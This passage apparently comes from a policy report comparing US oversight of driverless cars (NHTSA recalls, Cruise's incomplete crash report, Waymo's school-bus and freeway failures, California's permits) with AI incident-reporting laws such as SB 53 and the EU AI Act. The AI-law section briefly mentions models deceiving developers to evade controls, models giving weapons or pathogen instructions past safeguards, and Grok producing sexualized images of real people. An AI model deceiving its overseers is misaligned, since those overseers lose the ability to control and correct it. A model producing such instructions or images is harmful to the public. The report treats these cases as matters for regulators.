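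Under such a shield, injured people would in effect give up compensation so that the government could get data. NHTSA's exemptions do not have this effect, because a passenger injured in a Zoox vehicle can still sue, and under federal law even full compliance with a safety standard does not free a carmaker from ordinary liability. A shield would also weaken the lawsuits that Sacks and others rely on as an alternative to approval. Legislators could limit the damage by having courts presume that an evaluated developer was careful unless a victim shows otherwise, for example by showing that the developer hid a known danger from its evaluators.

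Government contracts are a more promising incentive, because an agency can set conditions on what it buys without a new law. Cloud computing companies already accept independent security assessments and continued monitoring under FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to require documentation from suppliers of large language models, and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. This requirement was meant to ensure accuracy and political neutrality, but a contract could also require tests for dangerous abilities before each major update.

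A purchasing condition can apply to a developer that already complies with every law, which NHTSA's exemptions cannot do. But a developer with plenty of private customers can refuse to sell to the government. An agency that has built its work around one company's model may also be reluctant to enforce the condition, since it would lose the model.

The government could also offer land or electricity. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers, on terms that included evaluating the national security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July. Neither a company that had planned a data center around such a lease nor the government, which wanted the evaluations, could rely on the arrangement.

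### Whether such trades produce usable data

Opponents of these trades argue that the government weakens its rules and gets little useful information in return. How much it gives up depends on the rule. Waiving the wiper requirement for a driverless car doesn't reduce safety, but waiving a requirement to test diagnostic software on patients like those who will use it could reduce safety a great deal.

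NHTSA's experience partly supports what the critics say about the information. In December 2020, after years of issuing special exemptions, the agency wrote that no meaningful data existed on how driving software performed on the road. Most of the exempted projects had one or two vehicles, and a slow shuttle on a fixed route reveals little about how a robotaxi would perform in city traffic. NHTSA may still have learned from the projects how to supervise such vehicles, which would help explain why it modeled its new general exemptions on those projects.

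Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer. Britain opened one in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention. The finding does not show whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules afterward.

Zoox's demonstration reports are more useful than most because NHTSA defined the events numerically and required Zoox to report its mileage, which lets the agency compare one month with the next. But NHTSA tailors its conditions to each applicant, so reports from different companies may not be comparable.

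An agreement with an AI developer would need equally precise definitions from the start. The government could ask, for instance, how many conversations in a million got past the safeguards against weapons advice, and set the same sampling and grading rules for every company. It would also need a way to check the answers, because otherwise it would be granting an exemption in return for the developer's own summary of its conduct. Zoox had to keep video of each reported event for at least four months so that NHTSA could compare the written report with what happened. An AI developer could likewise preserve a random sample of its records, with users' names removed, for an evaluator to grade independently.

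## Reporting, investigation and recall instead of approval before release

Most driverless cars in the United States need no exemption, so NHTSA has to supervise them mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls. People on the road bear the risk of a fault until the company fixes it, so their safety depends heavily on how quickly NHTSA learns of the fault and whether the repair works.

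### Why NHTSA cannot approve cars before sale

Congress passed the Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history of NHTSA by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, Congress expected the agency to work mainly by writing standards. These standards would make carmakers develop safety technology they would otherwise have ignored. Congress added the recall power almost as an afterthought and expected little from it, because faulty equipment caused a very small share of crashes.

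NHTSA buys the cars it tests from dealers, so it tests what customers get, whereas under an approval system a maker may submit a specially built prototype. This difference was a good argument for self-certification when cars changed little after sale, but it is weaker now that a software update can change how a car drives.

In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016, NHTSA raised premarket approval as an option for automated vehicles. This would require Congress to ban the sale of any such vehicle until NHTSA had assessed and approved it. The review would include driving behavior that no federal standard addressed. Because no tests for that behavior existed, officials would at first have to rely on engineering judgment.

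NHTSA also described a hybrid of self-certification and approval before release. Makers would keep certifying that their vehicles met existing standards, such as those for brakes and headlights. NHTSA, or outside experts working under it, would approve only the features that no standard covered. Once NHTSA had written a standard for a feature, makers could certify that feature themselves.

NHTSA said explicitly that it was not endorsing approval. Approval would have required a new law, and replacing self-certification with it altogether would also have required a much larger agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft, had pointed out that it deals with only a few manufacturers and rarely has to review an entirely new airliner; carmakers, by contrast, bring out new models every year.

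The policy as a whole drew 160 comments, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* (2017). In *Public Interest Comment*, written for the libertarian Niskanen Center, Hagemann (2016) argued that requiring approval would delay a technology that could save lives and that NHTSA had little experience judging software. He cited an estimate that the FAA had spent eight years and 200,000 staff hours on the Boeing 787. If NHTSA had to have approval power, he wanted the agency to bear the burden of proof whenever it refused an applicant.

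An eight-year review like the 787's, begun in 2016, would have ended in 2024, about four years after Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public. The comparison is extreme, though, because nobody proposed reviewing a robotaxi as thoroughly as an airliner.

The next administration dropped the idea when it replaced the policy with the voluntary 2017 guidance, and Congress has not given NHTSA an approval power since.

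### How NHTSA came to rely on recalls

NHTSA did not set out to regulate mainly through recalls. Mashaw and Harfst found that the agency lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including those over airbags and truck brakes. Judges wanted evidence from real use that a technology worked, but NHTSA could hardly supply it when carmakers had not yet adopted the technology.

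The same courts gave NHTSA leeway on recalls. In cases over wheels, wipers and other parts, they let the agency prove a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a part that mattered for safety. The agency did not have to explain what caused the failures or show that they had hurt anyone. It could also count failures caused by foreseeable misuse, such as overloading.

Congress also pushed NHTSA away from writing rules and toward recalls. Drivers hated a device in 1974 models that stopped the car from starting until they buckled up, so Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it. The same law doubled the fines and made carmakers repair recalled vehicles free of charge. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped writing major rules. Carmakers and suppliers recalled about 162 million vehicles and pieces of equipment for safety defects from 1966 through 1985, and about 641 million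 over the next thirty years.

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that all this activity has made the roads much safer. They cite a federal survey in which vehicle failures accounted for only 2.4 percent of crashes, and driver error and road conditions for about 95 percent. They also mention a more favorable study, which estimated that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent.

Their doubt applies less to driverless cars. When software misjudges a left turn, the mistake may be a defect subject to recall, unlike a human driver's error, and the company can correct it in every car it owns. The recall power therefore covers far more causes of crashes than Congress imagined in 1966.

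It is less clear how many mistakes make a defect. NHTSA said in 2016 that it would apply the old test to automated driving, but that test suits wheels, which should never break. All drivers make some mistakes, and a fleet that makes millions of turns will make more than a trivial number of bad ones even if it drives better than people do. NHTSA has avoided this problem so far by focusing on conduct that almost nobody would defend, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

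### From a crash report to a recall

Most of NHTSA's regular information on automated driving comes from the Standing General Order. Under the current version, a company has five days to report a serious crash involving an ADS, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital or sets off an airbag. The company reports less serious crashes monthly.

The April 2025 amendment, which took effect that June, relaxed the order. Companies no longer have to report the most serious crashes within one day. They do not have to report ADS crashes that cause only minor property damage, with the threshold set at $1,000, or Level 2 crashes merely because a vehicle was towed. The amendment also ended duplicate reports of the same crash and monthly reports from companies that had no crashes.

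NHTSA says that most of the crashes companies used to report are still reportable, and that the ones it dropped seldom led to any follow-up. It surely lost no useful information by ending duplicate and empty reports. Dropping minor crashes is more debatable, because a fault that causes a scraped bumper in a parking lot may also cause a serious crash at higher speed. A regulator that learns about defects mainly from crashes should want reports of the minor ones too.

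NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems from June 2025, when the change took effect, through the end of the year. NHTSA says that by July 2026 its contacts with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls across both kinds of system. If reports continued to arrive at the same pace, NHTSA opened about one investigation for every 370 reports.

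That ratio isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, because many reports describe a human driver running into a robotaxi that did nothing wrong. Readers can also tell very little from the count of 517 about how dangerous the software is, because the order does not require companies to report how many miles they drove.

An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation asks the company for data and explanations. If the office is still concerned, it can begin an engineering analysis, which may include its own tests. NHTSA can then ask for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting, order the recall and defend the order in court.

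Few cases get that far, because most companies would rather announce a recall themselves. A company that concludes its vehicle has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, and it faces fines and bad publicity if officials discover that it knew earlier. Mashaw and Harfst report that manufacturers incurred $470 million in fines in 2015 for failing to report defects and carry out recalls properly.

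NHTSA can open an investigation within days of a crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and the agency opened an investigation five days later. Its summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists a report under the Standing General Order as the reason for the investigation.

The order is less useful for dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 because of media reports, according to its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is illegal but isn't a crash, so the order didn't require the company to report it. NHTSA could add traffic violations, which AV STEP would have covered, to the permanent reporting rule it is now drafting.

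### The crash report Cruise left incomplete

Reporting works only if the reports are complete. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

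Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. Cruise held video meetings with officials the day after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and its owner General Motors, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Some had planned to play the video instead of describing the dragging, but connection problems interrupted it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence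 an investigation.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, about three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. In September 2024, almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to give the agency more information about its operations and safety plans. The settlement with prosecutors added a $500,000 fine.

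General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so $2 million was a small penalty for hiding the most important fact about a crash. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. The decisive action therefore came from a state agency whose permission Cruise needed, because the agency that had ordered crash reporting had no permit to suspend.

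The truth came out because the car had recorded the crash on video, a badly injured woman was in the hospital, and several agencies were asking questions and comparing what they had heard. If the robotaxi had driven too close to a pedestrian and then pulled away, the agencies might never have learned that the account they were given was incomplete.

### Whether Waymo's fixes worked

A company that owns its whole fleet can carry out a software recall much faster than a carmaker can replace a part. Owners of ordinary cars have to bring them to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo can send an update to every car it operates and confirm that each one received it, although this doesn't show that the update solves the problem.

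Waymo's school bus recall came after public schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's official notice of the defect, explains that the cars would slow or stop for a school bus but start again before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop sign.

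Waymo had finished updating its cars by November 17, 2025, and filed the recall on December 10, so the recall recorded a repair that Waymo had already made. When it filed, there were already signs that the repair was incomplete. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted five violations in November and another on December 1, and that the district said violations had continued after updates.

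The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to. She asked because NHTSA had no quick way to require it, and Waymo continued to operate near schools. The 2016 policy had suggested that Congress let the agency order an immediate stop when a vehicle presented an imminent hazard, but Congress never passed such a law.

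Two more incidents followed in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. The NTSB opened its own investigation and has not yet determined the cause. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA (2026) says that most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo had finished the repair.

NHTSA took less than two months to get from an investigation to a recall, but almost a year to begin formally asking whether the recall had worked. It had no school bus test that Waymo's update had to pass. NHTSA has had to attempt corrective action without standards for driving performance or the design process. Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, proposed combining such standards with "prompt corrective action" when something still goes wrong (Vincent (2021), in *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous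 Vehicle Deployment and Safety*).

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). A later update may have fixed the problem, but most schools close for the summer, and police don't ticket every violation. The number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars have met since March, and how often the cars responded correctly, would be much better evidence.

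Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 cases by the time of a recall that June. Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service and prepared a software update. Waymo later returned to the freeways, and further incidents followed.

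On November 19, shortly after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 4,488 vehicles were affected, the whole fleet. One recall covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. When it filed, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had halted freeway rides nationwide. It said these events had caused no collisions or injuries.

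The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, something blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished that update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

The problem with closed lanes may be somewhat different from the fault Waymo tried to fix in June, since a construction zone can confuse software in many ways. That would still show a weakness in using recalls to regulate the software's judgment. A recall corrects the situations that engineers have identified, and the next construction zone may be laid out differently. Waymo's much lower rate of injury crashes suggests that its cars are safer than human drivers overall, but that average did not help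 anyone predict these failures.

### What approval missed in the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had the approval power that NHTSA lacks, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS relied on a single sensor, which wrongly showed the nose too high. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the review to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

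In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of that deception, the manuals that airlines used to train their pilots did not mention MCAS. Like NHTSA with Cruise, the FAA depended on the company for the facts. An approval is unreliable if the information behind it is false, and a company that misleads officials after a crash may also mislead them before a sale.

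The FAA also responded poorly to the first crash. It estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX only when many other countries had already done so.

But the FAA's powers were useful once it decided to act. It grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing could not return it to service until the FAA had examined the new software and new pilot training. Waymo, by contrast, decided for itself when its school bus repair was finished, and NHTSA began a formal check much later. A regulator could have the FAA's power over repairs without having to approve every product in advance.

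One failed approval is also weak evidence against approval in general. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Aircraft approval was only one of the reasons, along with pilot training, air traffic control and careful investigation of small incidents. Aviation also relies heavily on reports after release, including reports of near misses.

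### AI laws that rely on reports

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. None of these laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The table gives the main terms as of early December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
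| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties begin above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, on nearly the same test | Developers of general models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
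| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty would be $600 million at 3 percent, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The California fine may still embarrass a company, but as with Cruise, the money alone would not change a large developer's plans.

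The laws also differ over what counts as an incident. California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it leads to death or injury. They must also report a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, the developer must report it when the deception happens outside a test and materially raises the catastrophic risk.

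Deception is the only one of these that a developer must report even if nobody has been hurt. Most near misses would go unreported, much as NHTSA's crash order did not cover the school bus incidents. If a model gave someone useful instructions for making a pathogen and the person then lost interest, SB 53 would probably not require a report, even though California would have good reason to want one.

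The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment and violations of fundamental rights. Under the code of practice, a developer that has signed the chapter on severe risks must make its first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. It must then send updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

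The public will see less of these reports than of car crash reports. NHTSA publishes crash reports on its website, although companies can ask it to withhold some details. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027.

Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's safety framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. As of early December, there appear to be no public penalties under SB 53 and no public fines on developers of general models under the EU's AI Act.

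Officials moved faster where an older law already covered the harm. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people without their consent. California's attorney general demanded within weeks that xAI stop, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. Both needed only to argue that the images were illegal, without deciding whether Grok was a safe model in general.

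### What AI regulators would still need

AI law has no settled idea of what counts as a defect. For cars, decades of court cases help NHTSA decide when a faulty wheel or brake is a defect. A language model gives some wrong answers every day, and no law states how many dangerous ones are too many. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but a vague framework contains fewer specific commitments to break. OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project shows how much can depend on the framework's wording.

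A legislature could begin with specific failures, as NHTSA has in practice. It could declare a model defective if a known and repeatable method gets it to give detailed instructions for a weapon capable of mass killing. Testers could check this without first agreeing on what makes a model safe. A list of such failures would always be incomplete, but the developer would have to fix any listed failure even if no one had been hurt.

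California and New York also lack a recall power. California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53 but cannot use the law to make a developer repair or withdraw a model. New York's law doesn't provide that power either. The European Commission has it but has yet to show how quickly it would use it.

In one respect, recalling an AI model should be easier than recalling a car. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch every user to an older version within hours, though this doesn't help if the older version has the same fault. The developer can't switch every user back if it has released the model's weights to the public.

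Waymo's experience suggests that a recall power should include a check on the repair. A developer might block the exact wording that produced a dangerous answer but miss dozens of similar wordings that still produce one. Before the developer could close the case, an independent evaluator could try new variations and report how often they succeeded. This would take days or weeks, whereas a year passed before NHTSA opened its recall query.

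Regulators would also need to know how much people use each model. Suppose one developer reports ten serious incidents in a billion tasks and another reports five in 100 million. The second has half as many incidents but five times the rate. None of the three laws requires developers to regularly report usage counts along with their incidents, so an official who compared only the totals would first investigate the developer with the lower rate.

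Developers already have these numbers, because they use them to bill customers and plan their computing. They may object that competitors would learn from the data, but a regulator could keep the exact figures confidential and publish only the rates. The figures should separate chat from work that a model does on its own for hours, since the two carry different risks. Zoox had to report mileage even for its small demonstration fleet, and reporting a count of tasks would be much less trouble for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

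## Staff, expertise and the division of power between Washington and the states

Every method of oversight needs staff, whether to read safety cases, design tests, set the conditions of each exemption or check whether a recall has worked. NHTSA has lost about 30 percent of its staff since 2024, and it never had many specialists in driving software. Meanwhile, California has decided for itself which driverless cars may use its roads. Congress is considering bills that would limit such state powers over both cars and general AI.

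### NHTSA's staff and its backlog of rules

NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Most of the departures came by July 2025, some through early retirement. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had not cut any safety-critical employees (Claims Journal, 2025). But the agency loses an experienced investigator's knowledge whether the investigator retires early or is laid off.

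NHTSA does not appear to publish how many of its employees work on automated driving. Press reports from early 2025 described an automation safety office of about seven people that had just lost three of them. Other offices also deal with driving software, including the one that investigates defects, so the agency's total is higher than seven. Still, the automation safety office was very small for such a difficult subject. If two specialists needed half a year to examine one company's safety case properly, the 29 companies that NHTSA once expected to take part in AV STEP would have required 29 specialists working full time for a year. AV STEP would have passed much of that work to assessors paid by the companies, but NHTSA would still have needed staff who could judge the quality of the assessments.

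NHTSA was slow even at its peak. Congress ordered 57 rules in transportation laws from 2012, 2015 and 2021, and the agency had completed 38 of them by its report of December 2024. It had completed 32 a year earlier, according to NHTSA (2024). At six a year, the remaining 19 would take until early 2028. Congress ordered a rule on rear seat belt reminders in 2012, and NHTSA did not issue it until January 2025, though the subject is much simpler than driving competence.

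A shortage of staff explains only part of the delays. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials and outside experts about the causes, and they cited each administration's priorities and the complexity of the issues as well as resources. GAO also found that NHTSA did not consistently plan its rules with milestones. A 2026 bill would require it to do so, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

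Money does seem to help, though. NHTSA (2024) partly credited extra funding from the 2021 law for the 37 final rules it had completed in three years. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by 6.8 percent, and Congress provided $23 million less than it requested. NHTSA is therefore starting on its hardest standard with far fewer people than it had when it was falling behind on easier ones.

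### Government evaluators of general AI

The American and British governments both test frontier models, but with very different resources. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, roughly eight times the American figure. The American center has had a much smaller staff, although it does not seem to publish a count.

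Both the British and American evaluators rely on developers for access, because neither country has a law that lets its evaluators demand a model before release. Britain's advantage is that its large team can spend weeks attacking a model's safeguards and build new tests when the old ones become too easy. A small team has to concentrate on a few dangers and take the developer's word about the rest, though the American center can partly make up for its size by drawing on weapons experts elsewhere in the government.

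Hiring AI researchers is difficult for any government. Most US federal salaries stop at around $200,000, and an experienced researcher can earn several times that at a frontier developer. Some researchers will accept less because they think the work is important, but an agency that depends on them can lose them quickly if the work becomes frustrating or their jobs look insecure.

The Commerce Department set up the American center and renamed it without a new law, so a future secretary could also shrink or close it. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would write existing federal AI programs into law. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections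 for Three Years* (2026). METR's November review was slow and covered only one section of one company's report, so doing eight full audits a year would require a sizable team.

### California's permits

California passed its first law on automated vehicles in 2012 and has allowed driverless ones, with a permit, since 2018. A company needs a permit from the state's DMV before its cars can drive themselves on public roads. There are separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deploying the vehicles, for instance in a commercial service. NHTSA has no power to require such approval before use.

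California's DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. Most companies must now drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before they can test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before they can deploy. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no other state requires a specific number of test miles. Fifty thousand miles is far too few to prove that a system is safe. Human drivers nationally cause about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles, so even poor software would probably get through 50,000 miles without hurting anyone. But if the software made a serious mistake every 5,000 miles, the company and the DMV could expect to see about ten over that distance.

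The California DMV's rules require a company to have tested its system enough to satisfy the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV can refuse a permit if it isn't satisfied. Applicants must also describe their safety case, which the DMV reviews, sometimes with the help of outside experts.

A company with a permit also has to apply again before it drives on a new type of road, enters a new area or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates passenger services. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Waymo still needed the commission's approval for San Diego after the DMV enlarged the company's territory.

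The DMV used to have no formal penalty milder than suspending or revoking a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits only after the dragging incident that October. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV had acted formally against only two companies in eight years. The other was Pony.ai, one of whose test cars hit a road divider and a sign in 2021.

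The new rules let California's DMV restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, road types or hours instead of shutting the company down. NHTSA's operational authorizations give it similar flexibility, but only over vehicles that need a federal exemption. California can restrict any driverless fleet on its roads, including one made up of conventional cars.

### The November 2026 freeway ban

Waymo began returning to freeways on July 29, starting in Phoenix, after its first pause of 2026 over construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

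On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both deployment and driverless testing. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The new rules let the DMV restrict a permit immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the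 restriction stays in force in the meantime.

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It said it was working with state officials to resume freeway driving. It also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that these had been the only areas outside California with freeway service. Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

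The DMV imposed the ban six days after the first of these incidents, and it did not have to prove a defect or wait for an injury. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. NHTSA had no comparable control over Waymo's return to the freeways in July or over its school bus repair.

California's system succeeded only after earlier failures, however. The DMV had allowed Waymo onto the freeways. It had imposed restrictions after similar incidents on May 18, but the corrective measures that followed did not prevent further incidents. In this case, advance approval accomplished less than the power to withdraw it. The public did not learn of the order until November 17, six days after it took effect.

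The ban may also reduce safety, because some passengers will instead take a car with a human driver on the freeway, and Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes is much lower than that of human drivers. But the DMV kept this effect fairly small by letting the service continue on city streets. Under its old rules, the DMV could only have suspended the whole service or tried to persuade Waymo to act voluntarily.

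### The industry's complaint and the cities' reply

Companies complain about a patchwork of state rules, and driverless trucks are the best example. Texas allowed them for years while California barred even the testing of heavy ones, so a driverless truck bound from Texas to Los Angeles would have needed a human driver once it reached California. California's new rules open its roads to such trucks, but most must first complete 500,000 miles of testing at each stage.

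The complaint is weaker for robotaxis, which usually stay in one metropolitan area. A company expanding to a new city has to learn its streets, weather and emergency services anyway, and the state's paperwork is probably a small part of the work. The industry also does not always object to California's rules. In California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed the 2026 version as "a clear, workable path to test and deploy".

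City officials have to deal with the cars when something goes wrong. During the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. When an emergency official tells a company to clear an area, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

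NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) summarizes a letter in which the association of city transport officials asked NHTSA for better guidance on getting automated vehicles away from emergency scenes quickly, which its members have had trouble doing. It also asked for clearer expectations for remote assistance. NACTO does not oppose the technology and thinks it could help people poorly served by existing transport, such as those with visual disabilities. In reply to the industry, it argues that a national framework has to deal with what happens on city streets. NHTSA's current guidance is voluntary, so cities could not enforce it even if the agency accepted every suggestion.

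### What the SELF DRIVE Act would take from the states

For now, states can set their own rules for driving competence, because NHTSA has no standard that would displace them. The SELF DRIVE Act would displace some of these rules even without such a standard. Under the original text, published by Bill Sponsor, a state could not prohibit "in whole or in part" the sale of an ADS, or its introduction into interstate commerce, once the manufacturer had developed a safety case. States would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety inspections, insurance rules and control of congestion, and injured people could still sue.

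It is unclear whether California's freeway ban would have been legal under this clause. The state could argue that it had restricted where a car may drive, which is a matter of traffic law, and had not stopped anyone from selling it. Waymo could answer that a robotaxi company does not sell cars, and that a state partly prohibits its product by withholding a deployment permit. Sidley expects the bill to raise complex questions about how much authority the states would keep. Courts might take years to settle them, and a DMV that feared losing might hesitate to act in the meantime.

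The bill would also stop states from requiring manufacturers to report crashes to them. Companies must now send the DMV the same crash reports they send NHTSA, and would have to keep doing so even if NHTSA canceled its own order. The bill would instead create a national database that state agencies could access. Companies would have at least 30 days to report a crash, compared with five days for a serious one now. But they would also have to report their mileage every three months, at least for the first several years, which would let officials calculate crash rates for every fleet.

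### The same dispute over state AI laws

Congress has also argued about whether to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage these laws through an executive order in December 2025. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws on that list. He also asked for a proposal that Congress could enact.

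Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. The government can argue that a state is unconstitutionally burdening interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. No court appears to have struck down California's SB 53, which was still in force in early December 2026.

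Congress could displace these laws much more securely, but so far it has only discussed doing so. Democrats opposed the House draft within hours of its release, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. The Senate draft that Stan described in September has not become law either. The table compares these two drafts with the SELF DRIVE Act and the bill on automated trucks and buses.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What the federal government would require |
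|---|---|---|
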